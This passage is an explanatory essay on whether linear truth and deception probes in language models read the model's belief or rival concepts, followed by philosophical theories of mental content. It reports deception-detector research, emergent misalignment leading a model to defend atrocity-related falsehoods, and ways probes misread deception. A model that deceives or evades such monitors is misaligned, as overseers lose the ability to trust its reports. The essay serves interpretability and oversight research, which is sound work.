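- It affirms a link between things that belong together, such as Paris and France, without a "not".
- A character in the text believes it (the character may be one the model is playing).

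A few statements are enough to separate some of these:

| Statement | True? | Likely as text? | Widely believed? | Names things that belong together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | no | yes |
| The colour red makes bulls angry | no | yes | yes | yes |

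The first two rows are typical training data, and all four columns agree on them. The other rows are conflict items.

### The reporter that imitates a human

The hardest of these rivals to exclude is the human labeller's judgement. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would then look fine to a human, although the AI has registered the theft somewhere in its activations.

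To extract that knowledge, researchers train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's activations. They can train it only on cases where humans know the answer. A reporter could answer all of those cases correctly either by translating the AI's knowledge or by predicting what a human watching the video would think. The two methods give different answers only when the human is fooled, and in those cases the training label is wrong or missing.

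A truth probe is a very small reporter, and "the model believes it" and "a human would say so" are co-extensive on its labelled data, so the data can't determine which one it tracks. Conflict items, which would separate the two, are unusually hard to find. Anyone can see that an elephant is both living and large, but a statement separates truth from the labeller's opinion only if the labeller gets it wrong, and a labeller who knew that would change the label. Researchers can partly solve this by imitating a labeller who knows less than they do, as in the bulls example. This tests whether the probe tracks what an average person would say, but not whether it tracks what a well-informed expert would say.

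### Statements with "not"

Negation was the first rival to cause serious trouble. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and tested each probe on a subject that it had not seen in training. This was a sensible precaution against memorising, much like a control task, and the probes did well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for the language model LLaMA 30B and added statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the ranges of accuracy over three layers, in percent:

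| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

For the last column, the training data included both the ordinary version of every test statement and negated statements about the other subject. The probes still did only a little better than guessing.

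Negation evidently changed the original probes' scores, though not in the way it changes a statement's truth. A probe that ignored the word "not" and was right about 82% of scientific facts would be right about only 18% of their negations. The original probes were right about 37–41% of the negations, which is between 18% and chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found some feature that correlates with truth in the training set. They listed other properties that would have done equally well on the original data, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "asserted in textbooks". They argued that more data can rule out some of these but not all, because a researcher has to be able to label the data. Nobody can confidently label the contested or obscure statements that would separate more of the rivals.

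The rebuilt probes used the last, fourth-from-last and eighth-from-last of 60 layers, which may have made the task harder. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), truth is easiest to separate linearly in the early to middle layers, and later layers either lose the information or no longer separate it linearly. The rebuilt probes were non-linear, which should have helped. The same work describes a later classifier that told truths from lies with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

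### Searching for truth without labels

One way to avoid copying the labeller's mistakes is not to use labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher turns each question into a pair of opposite statements and trains a probe to give them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimise

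*L* = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A pair scored 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards confident answers. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

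Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the question can bring the loss to zero. Suppose a probe sets *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 for cities whose names begin with a vowel, and does the reverse for all other cities. Every pair adds up to 1 and its smaller member is 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe detects only whether the name begins with a vowel.

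A probe can detect a feature only if the activations carry it in a form the probe can read, which is why probes tend to find prominent features. Farquhar and colleagues set up experiments in which unsupervised methods produced classifiers for a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem, for example in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

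The word "not" is a prominent feature. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on simple statements and their negations, the loss was close to zero but accuracy was only 50–57%. (CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the researcher takes the better of the two readings and accuracy can't fall below 50%.) On the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without "not" and 0.035 for statements with it, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation.

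Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by shifting the activations so that both groups had the same average. A linear probe then gives both groups the same average score and can't sort them cleanly by "not". The figures above come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can use differences that remain after the shift. However, Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from their other attempts.

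Another finding in favor of CCS was that its probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Some researchers took gaps like this as a sign that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) questioned that reading in *Cognitive Dissonance* and looked for other ways a probe and a model's output can disagree. We would also expect this gap if the probe detected something other than belief that tracked the truth a little better than the answers did.

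### Separating truth from likelihood

A language model's main training task is to predict text, so likelihood is a more credible rival than vowels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured how closely the two go together. They compared each statement's truth with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it:

| Statements | Correlation in ordinary form | Correlation in negated form |
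|---|---|---|
| The city of … is in … | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| The Spanish word … means … | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Truth and likelihood are negatively correlated on the negated statements because the model's top choice of country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. A probe that followed likelihood would do well on the ordinary statements and badly on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also built a set of 10,000 texts that state no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these texts learns only likelihood, so researchers can check whether it also sorts true statements from false ones.

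"The Geometry of Truth" suggests that small models may represent something simpler than truth, such as "close association". Write *t* for truth and *a* for association, each +1 or −1. In ordinary statements, *a* = *t*, and in negated ones, *a* = −*t*. If a network represents only association, true and false statements will separate in opposite directions in the two sets. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, statements about cities and their negations did separate in opposite directions. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and aligned in later ones still. A similar change came with model size. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model and the same in the 70B model.

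Training on both sets together removes the correlation between *a* and truth, so relying on association no longer helps a probe predict truth. Researchers now train this way routinely, which is the main practical change to come from the negation failures.

For the same reason, Marks and Tegmark prefer probes that subtract one class average from the other. The subtraction cancels any feature that varies independently of truth, whereas logistic regression can blend such a feature into the score. The advice holds only for balanced data, as the horses-on-grass example showed.

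"The Geometry of Truth" also had LLaMA-2-13B judge "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with activations copied in from a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Copying the activations at the end of the sentence pushed the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", so later layers do use them. But replacing Chicago with Toronto makes the statement true, likely and closely associated, so the swap alone can't show which of these the model was using. A pair such as "Chicago is not in Canada" and "Toronto is not in Canada" would separate truth from the other two, because the true statement is the less likely and less closely associated one.

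### Relabelling fiction as truth

"Smallville is in Kansas" is true in the Superman comics, though no such town exists there in the real world. Whether a truth probe should accept the sentence depends on what we mean by truth, and a researcher can train a probe to accept it or to reject it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of probe on sixteen open models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*.

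They used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some were ordinary truths and falsehoods. Others came from well-known fiction, and a third group used made-up names that no model can have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They first trained a probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) to separate the ordinary truths from everything else. Then they moved one other group into the "true" class, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many ordinary truths received a different verdict. As a check, they did the same with random numbers in place of activations. These are the shares that changed, in percent:

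| Subject | Made-up names now "true" | Fiction now "true" | Random numbers now "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Medical uses | 12.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Word definitions | 40.6 | 8.2 | 7.3 |

Relabelling fiction did less damage than relabelling random numbers in two of the three subjects. This is probably because fictional statements form their own cluster, far from ordinary truths and falsehoods, so the probe can move them across its boundary without changing how it classifies the rest. Made-up statements lie close to both ordinary truths and falsehoods. Dies and colleagues conclude that the stability of a model's truth representation depends on how familiar the content is.

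The 40.6% figure overstates the contrast. The dataset has 3,500 made-up word definitions and 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" class was made up. For cities, the made-up share was 39%. This share can't be the whole explanation, because it was lowest for medicine (25%), where more verdicts changed than for cities. The original probes were also weak. By the paper's counts, they had already rejected about 6% of the true statements about cities, 23% of those about medicine and 30% of the true word definitions.

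The experiment gives limited evidence about which of the rival concepts a model represents. "True" and "true, including in well-known fiction" lead to nearly the same verdicts on ordinary truths, so ordinary truths can't distinguish them. Fictional statements could, but the researchers included labelled examples of them in the training data, so the probe learned how to classify them from those labels. A more direct test would train a probe without any fiction and then check how it classifies statements about Smallville.

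### Four standards for belief

Accuracy on one more dataset will not turn a truth probe into a belief probe. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model is in a position to know.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true.
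- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in the way one relies on a belief when deciding what to write.

It matters whether the network uses what a probe finds, because a probe can draw accurate answers from a network's beliefs even when those answers differ from what the network believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who predicts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares based on his own forecasts.

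*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) is the most direct test of all four standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on activations and on single attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text). Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence that the models use that direction. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results for attention heads were especially encouraging.

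This is a considerable improvement on 2023, but researchers still dispute whether models have a single truth direction across subjects. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a recent hypothesis that models have a range of truth directions, some general and others specific to one domain. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares the angles between directions from different tasks and tests each probe on the other tasks. A direction learned from mixed training data may stay the same across subjects because the probe has averaged several narrower directions.

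The four standards exclude some of the rivals. Likelihood, for instance, fails the coherence standard because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are both likely as text. A representation of what a well-informed human would say is harder to exclude. It is accurate, about as coherent as the human, and covers every subject, and using it would help a model predict human writing. It could meet all four standards without being the model's own view, so the standards help to decide whether a representation is belief-like but don't settle whose belief it is.

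### Whose belief?

Language models encode what characters believe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found attention heads in Mistral-7B from which a linear probe could predict the beliefs of a story's protagonist, and other heads from which it could predict those of an all-knowing observer. The conflict items here are stories in which the protagonist is mistaken.

The two kinds of belief may be stored together. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. In three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, Steele and colleagues found the part of the activation that carried the colour for questions about Anna and inserted its contents into a run where the question was about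 reality. The model's answer moved 87–95% of the way to the inserted colour. The same part of the activation seems to hold the colour in both cases, with a separate mechanism selecting Anna's version or the real one according to the question. A probe on the shared part would read whichever version the question calls for, so its direction can't represent "belief" or "reality" alone.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements that people of the period believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements those people would have rejected. They scaled the probe's output to average 0 on simple false statements and 1 on simple true ones.

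After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on answers in character, it played its part well, but the probe score for the old beliefs rose by only 0.05 on this scale. When the researchers inserted such a claim as the model's own answer and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended it only 14% of the time. A more thorough method of character training raised the probe score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%. So under light role-play, the probe score mostly does not track the character's beliefs.

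The absolute scores are less reassuring. The old beliefs scored about 0.38 before the fine-tuning and 0.43 after it, more than a third of the way from false to true. Falsehoods on the same topics that people of the period would have rejected scored about the same, so past belief doesn't explain the high scores. Statements about the aether may be harder to judge than statements about which country a city is in. A probe trained on easy facts can evidently give much less clear-cut scores on others.

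The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in general. In Llama 3.3 70B, this fine-tuning moved false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities 0.28 towards "true", and the model defended its falsehoods 56% of the time. The truth direction also rotated, to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. Sturgeon and colleagues read this as a change of worldview, though they accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

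### A flat-earther in the system prompt

The statements in that study came from outside the model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* instead used answers that the models wrote while playing one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. It defines a model's "default belief" as what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. It tests whether probes still rank answers by that default belief while the model is in character.

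An ordinary comparison would be too easy, because every false answer follows an instruction such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and every true one follows the standard assistant prompt. A probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the flat-earther prompt. They then built sets of conflict items for three named rivals:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely.
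- Character's belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for the answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

They tested eight probes from earlier work, a version of one of them adapted to chat, and a new probe of their own. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones:

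| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
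| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "Did you lie?" probe shows why the shared prompt matters. It scores 0.90, which makes it look like a good lie detector, but its score drops to 0.33 once the prompt no longer reveals the answer.

The compliance results are hard to generalise, although they look the most damaging. A flat-earth answer complies with the flat-earther prompt, but not a correct one. If compliance in general drove the scores, all the probes that fail the bracket test should also fail with the shared prompt, but two of them score about 0.9 there. Those two may be responding to something narrower, such as a broken formatting rule.

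The new probe is trained on plain facts, negated facts, and questions that the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. In those questions, the false answer follows the instruction and also gets more than 99% of the probability, so perfect scores on the matching tests are no surprise, as the paper says. The result with the shared prompt is better evidence, because the characters were not in the training data. Across Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the probe scored at least 0.90 on the character tests, with its lowest scores on characters from fictional worlds.

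At least one rival is still unidentified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three sets of conflict items but scored 0.17 with the shared prompt. Something other than likelihood, compliance with a format or a character's stated belief must therefore have reversed its ranking.

The plain-statement probe may have scored low partly because of the layer it used. Sturgeon and colleagues moved a probe of this type from plain text to chat and found that it was at chance in layers 24–30 of the same Llama model but reached 0.92 at layer 56. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* chose the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data, usually a middle layer.

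### What deception probes respond to

Some probes aim at deception more broadly, including misleading answers that contain no outright lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 of them and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. The best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. The probes evidently pick up different properties that are all called "deception".

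The labels may also be unreliable. Many datasets establish what a model believes in one setting, then put it under pressure in another and label a changed answer deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that the pressure may have changed the belief. Its researchers prompted Google's model Gemini to claim that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They thought it more accurate to say that the prompt had updated Gemini's beliefs about itself. If they are right, the "deceptive" label is wrong, and a probe that detects no lie is correct.

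*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes more care to first establish what the model believes. In one of its tests, the model answers a multiple-choice exam question ten times in a neutral setting, and the researchers keep the question only if all ten answers agree. They then add a hint that leads the model to switch its answer. They also drop any response that mentions the answer key, so nothing in the text reveals which answers are deceptive. This filtering rules out surface wording as a rival much better than a dataset built from honest and dishonest system prompts does. The Gemini problem remains, because a hint can persuade the model rather than pressure it.

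### Rivals separated and rivals left

| Rival to "the model believes it" | Separated from what the probe reads? | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed without "not" | Largely, if the training data include negated statements | Llama models from 8 to 70 billion parameters |
| Likely as text | Yes for probes trained on facts, no for several deception probes | Llama 3.3 70B, with similar findings on two Gemma models |
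| Believed by the character the model plays | Yes for the new probe, unevenly for the rest | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Compliant with an instruction | Yes for the new probe on all three models, and for the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 | The same three |
| True in well-known fiction | Researchers can train a probe either way, which leaves the model's own treatment open | Sixteen open models |
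| Widely believed | No | None |
| What a human labeller would say | No | None |
| True in fact | No | None |

The last row may be surprising after so much work on truth. To define default belief, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. That was reasonable for its purpose, but "true" and "the model believes it" have identical labels on the remaining questions, so the new probe's success isn't evidence for one over the other.

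The model's own errors would separate truth from what the model believes. A researcher could use the first step of the *Telling FIBS* procedure and keep questions to which a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. A probe for belief should accept those answers and a probe for truth should reject them. Popular misconceptions would be a poor choice, because most people share the model's error. Obscure facts that the model gets wrong would be better, because the wrong answer is not widely believed and a knowledgeable labeller would reject it.

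Such a test could show that a probe follows the model's belief where the model knows less than the labeller. The Alignment Research Center was worried about the reverse, where the model knows more. A probe might follow the model's belief on garbled facts but follow human opinion on questions that no human can check. Researchers have no labels for those questions, so they can't use labels to find out.

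## Criteria for choosing when no test separates the concepts

When researchers can't find conflict items for two concepts, they can still argue that one is the better answer. Philosophers have developed such arguments since the 1970s, mostly about the minds of people and animals, and their standard example is a frog. In philosophy, a theory of content explains why an internal state represents one thing and not another.

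A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Many of these are flies, so the frog gets fed. Some state in its visual system, here called *R*, sets off the snap. *R* might represent a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made the choice as hard as possible by supposing that, where the frog lives, all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that this is unrealistic.)

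Flicking a pellet past the frog won't show what *R* means, because everyone expects the frog to snap whatever the answer is. They disagree about whether the snap is a mistake. It is a mistake if *R* means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

### Which causal link depends on the other

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it, but then a state could never misrepresent anything. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this theory, her "cat" state means "cat or small fox", so she has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem in 1984.

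Fodor's solution, published in 1987 and revised in 1990, is to check which causal link depends on the other. Foxes set off Joan's "cat" state only because cats do and some foxes look like cats. If cats stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too. But if her eyesight improved and foxes no longer fooled her, cats would still set it off. The fox link depends on the cat link and not the reverse, so the state means "cat". Fodor called this asymmetric dependence.

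For the frog, this criterion favours "small, dark, moving thing". If flies became large and pale, the frog would ignore them and still snap at small, dark, moving things. If the frog stopped responding to small, dark, moving things, it would ignore ordinary flies too.

A researcher could try the same comparison on a neural network by training it to stop responding to one concept and checking whether it still responds to the other. But the frog responds to a small, dark, moving thing only because of the pattern the thing casts on its retina, and a projector could cast that pattern with no object there. The criterion therefore seems to favour "retinal pattern" or, for a network, a pattern of pixels or words.

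Fodor tried to block this result, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports no agreed way to separate the causes that fix content from the rest. Proposals for doing so tend to assume some fact about meaning. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that the asymmetric dependence must hold among the laws that actually govern the thinker's states, so imagining cases in which it holds is not enough.

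### What the state is for

Teleological theories start from biological function. On the usual account, the function of a trait is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. Learning can also create functions, so the theories can apply to trained networks. Functions allow for mistakes because a trait can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't do so.

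Fodor used the frog to object to these theories. If snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors, and the flies were the small, dark, moving things, then snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them just as much. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both answer the objection, but they reach opposite conclusions about what the frog represents.

Millikan looks at the system that uses *R* to move the frog's tongue. Natural selection favoured this system because it supplied food, which it could do only when there was something nutritious where the tongue landed. The fly's darkness did not nourish the frog. *R* therefore means "frog food there".

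Neander looks at the part that produces *R*. Natural selection can favour a visual system only for responses the system can make. The frog's eye responds to size, darkness and motion, but it cannot respond to nutritional value or to whether something belongs to the insect order Diptera. *R* therefore means "something small, dark and moving".

Critics object that Millikan's rule makes contents too specific. An infected fly, or a crow standing nearby, would also have stopped the snap from benefiting the frog, so the rule implies that *R* means "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no signal carrying information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of indicating them.

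Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with the example of the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag, and may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts this result, while on Neander's theory the state means "red".

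On Neander's own theory, the frog is almost never wrong. A frog that snaps at a pellet is right, since the pellet is small, dark and moving. A frog can still make mistakes, as when one with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. But the theory covers only perception, and nobody has shown how to extend it to thoughts whose objects can't cause them, such as thoughts about tomorrow.

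### What explains success

Nicholas Shea's theory, published in 2018, makes content the thing that explains how a system succeeds at its task. Shea looks for outcomes with three features:

- The system produces the outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
- Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival has stabilised the outcome. (A designer's purpose can also do this job.)
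- The system produces the outcome through internal components that stand in useful relations to the world, such as correlating with something in it.

For the frog, the outcome is getting fed, and the presence of food explains it, so Shea's rule leads to much the same answer as Millikan's. The objection about infected flies and crows may apply to it too. Other critics think the rule counts too many things as representing. For example, a plant that closes its flowers in response to both cold and darkness meets the first condition, if only barely. But Shea's framework suits neural networks better than Millikan's, because it doesn't require a clean division between the part that produces a representation and the part that uses it.

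Two experiments on the frog show what these theorists disagree about:

| Object | Does *R* occur? | If *R* occurs, does the snap feed the frog? |
|---|---|---|
| Dark pellet | yes | no |
| Pale fly | no | yes |

Fodor and Neander base the content of *R* on what causes it, and Millikan and Shea base it on what makes the frog's snap succeed. Both can be measured, and these philosophers could accept the same results and still disagree about which one determines the content. Further experiments on the frog won't resolve this disagreement.

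Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same division in work on neural networks. Researchers who ask which inputs activate a unit rely on information, and those who alter the unit and watch the output rely on use. Harding's criteria require both. According to Chalmers, philosophers widely believe that neither is enough alone for a complete theory. An account based on information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. An account based on use handles those concepts better but often leaves several answers open.

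### What training selects for

For a network, training plays the role of natural selection. If two concepts give the same labels on all the training data, the objective can't favour either of them, for the same reason that a probe can't. The trained network will still respond to an elephant in some way, and something other than the objective must determine how.

Suppose a network computes a score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The first input is 1 for living things and −1 for non-living ones. The second is 3 for small things and −3 for large ones, because size is more prominent in the pictures. In the training set, all the small things are living and all the large ones are non-living, so the network only receives (1, 3) with a target score of 1, or (−1, −3) with a target of −1.

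Both weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so *w*₂ is always three times *w*₁. Training to a perfect fit gives *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 0.3. For a mouse, life contributes 0.1 to the score and size contributes 0.9. An elephant has the inputs (1, −3) and scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which puts it with the cathedrals. Size determines the elephant's classification because it was the more prominent property in training, and the network would have put the elephant with the mouse if life had been more prominent.

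On Neander's approach, training selected a response to both properties, and mainly to size. Millikan's approach is harder to apply because training has no counterpart to the food that nourishes a frog. The loss compares the score with a stored 1 or −1, and neither life nor size affects that comparison. If content depended on why the labeller wrote the 1, a biologist who labelled the pictures by life and an engineer who labelled the same pictures by size would produce networks with identical weights but different contents.

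Many teleological theorists accept consequences like this. Their best-known example is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man, formed by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, so on the standard theories his brain states have no content, even though he talks just like the original. Differences in history that don't change the weights are of little use to someone who wants to predict what a network will do with an elephant.

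The same reasoning applies to truth. When a language model learns to predict text, the truth of a statement can affect the loss only through what people wrote. The model can therefore respond only to cues in the text that go with truth, much as the frog can respond only to cues that go with nutritional value. On Millikan's approach, a prediction succeeds when the author wrote the predicted words, which favours "a human would write this" over "this is true". Rewarding a model for code that runs, or for proofs that pass a checker, strengthens the case for truth on those subjects because correctness itself then decides the reward. Chalmers asks whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He calls the question tricky but thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world.

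### Green, grue and "mine"

Some rival concepts fit all the evidence but still seem absurd. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two concepts lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, but no evidence available today favours green over grue.

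David Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and such properties feature in the laws of nature. On his view, when two interpretations of a person fit equally well otherwise, the correct one is the one that assigns the more natural properties, so people mean green and not grue. The argument for such a rule is that without one, almost any interpretation can be made to fit, just as 2⁹⁰⁰ concepts fitted a hundred pictures.

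Naturalness is the best argument for "fly". Manolo Martínez argues that *R* refers to the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, motion and nutritional value so often occur together. But this argument depends on what counts as natural. Lewis took the properties of fundamental physics to be the most natural, and ranked other properties by how directly they can be defined in terms of those. "Small, dark and moving" is probably much easier to define that way than "fly", so it would count as more natural.

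Nobody can measure naturalness, so in practice researchers rely on their own sense of what is natural, which can mislead them. Othello-GPT, for example, stored whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine"), although most people find "black" a more natural property of a disc. "Mine" even resembles grue in form, because it applies to black discs on one player's turns and to white discs on the other's. If the data had included only black's turns, a researcher who chose between the concepts by naturalness would probably have chosen the wrong one.

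### Simple in which vocabulary?

One can measure simplicity by counting the words or symbols in a definition, but the count depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman showed this with "bleen", which applies to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all others if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find those words simple and would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen".

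Computer scientists measure the complexity of a pattern *x* by the length *K*(*x*) of the shortest program that produces it. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that

|*K*_A(*x*) − *K*_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*

for every pattern. The choice of language therefore matters little for very long patterns. But *c* can be larger than the whole difference between two short ones such as green and grue, so changing the language can reverse their order.

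In the frog's case too, which concept is shortest to express depends on the vocabulary. English has one word each for "fly" and "food" but needs four for "small, dark, moving thing". In a vocabulary of the features the frog's eye detects, "small, dark, moving thing" is the shortest of the three, and "food" is very hard to express.

For a network, the most relevant vocabulary is probably its own weights. In the network that learned from small living things, one can compare different ways of fitting the training data perfectly by the sum of their squared weights:

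| Basis of the score | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Size alone | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A penalty on large weights favours the mixture of size and life. Size alone needs slightly larger weights, and life alone needs much larger ones. This kind of simplicity is evidence about what the network learned, because training favours small weights. How simple a concept sounds in English is much weaker evidence. The solution with the smallest weights here matches neither "living" nor "small", so choosing the simpler of two English labels can hide the fact that both are wrong.

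### Can connectivity fix content by itself?

According to structural theories, internal states get their content because the relations among them match the relations among things in the world. On a map, for example, points that are close together stand for places that are close together. Williams and colleagues recommend these theories as an alternative to the usual information-based approach, and cite attempts to apply them to language models.

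The location of the frog's snap matches the location of the object, but this match is the same whether the object is described as a fly, food or a dark thing. It therefore doesn't determine which of the three the frog represents.

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* makes a stronger claim, that a network's connections can determine what its units represent. The experiments used small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with one output unit for each of the ten digits:

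1. Shuffle the ten output units, so that their order reveals nothing.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of units' incoming weights, which gives a ten-by-ten table.
3. Build a reference table by averaging those of five other networks whose output units are known.
4. Try all 3,628,800 ways of ordering the shuffled units and keep the one whose table is closest to the reference.

The method correctly identified every output unit in networks trained with dropout, but 38% in networks trained in the standard way (chance is 10%), although both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. When the method used only two units, its accuracy was exactly at chance, because the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A.

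The result shows that networks trained on the same task can develop the same relations among their units. But the names of the digits come from the five reference networks. If a researcher swapped "3" and "8" in the reference, the method would label every 3 unit an 8 unit just as consistently. If the researcher renamed "3" as "what a labeller would call a 3", the accuracy would still be 100%. So the connections determine a unit's place among the ten, but not which of several co-extensive descriptions of that place is correct.

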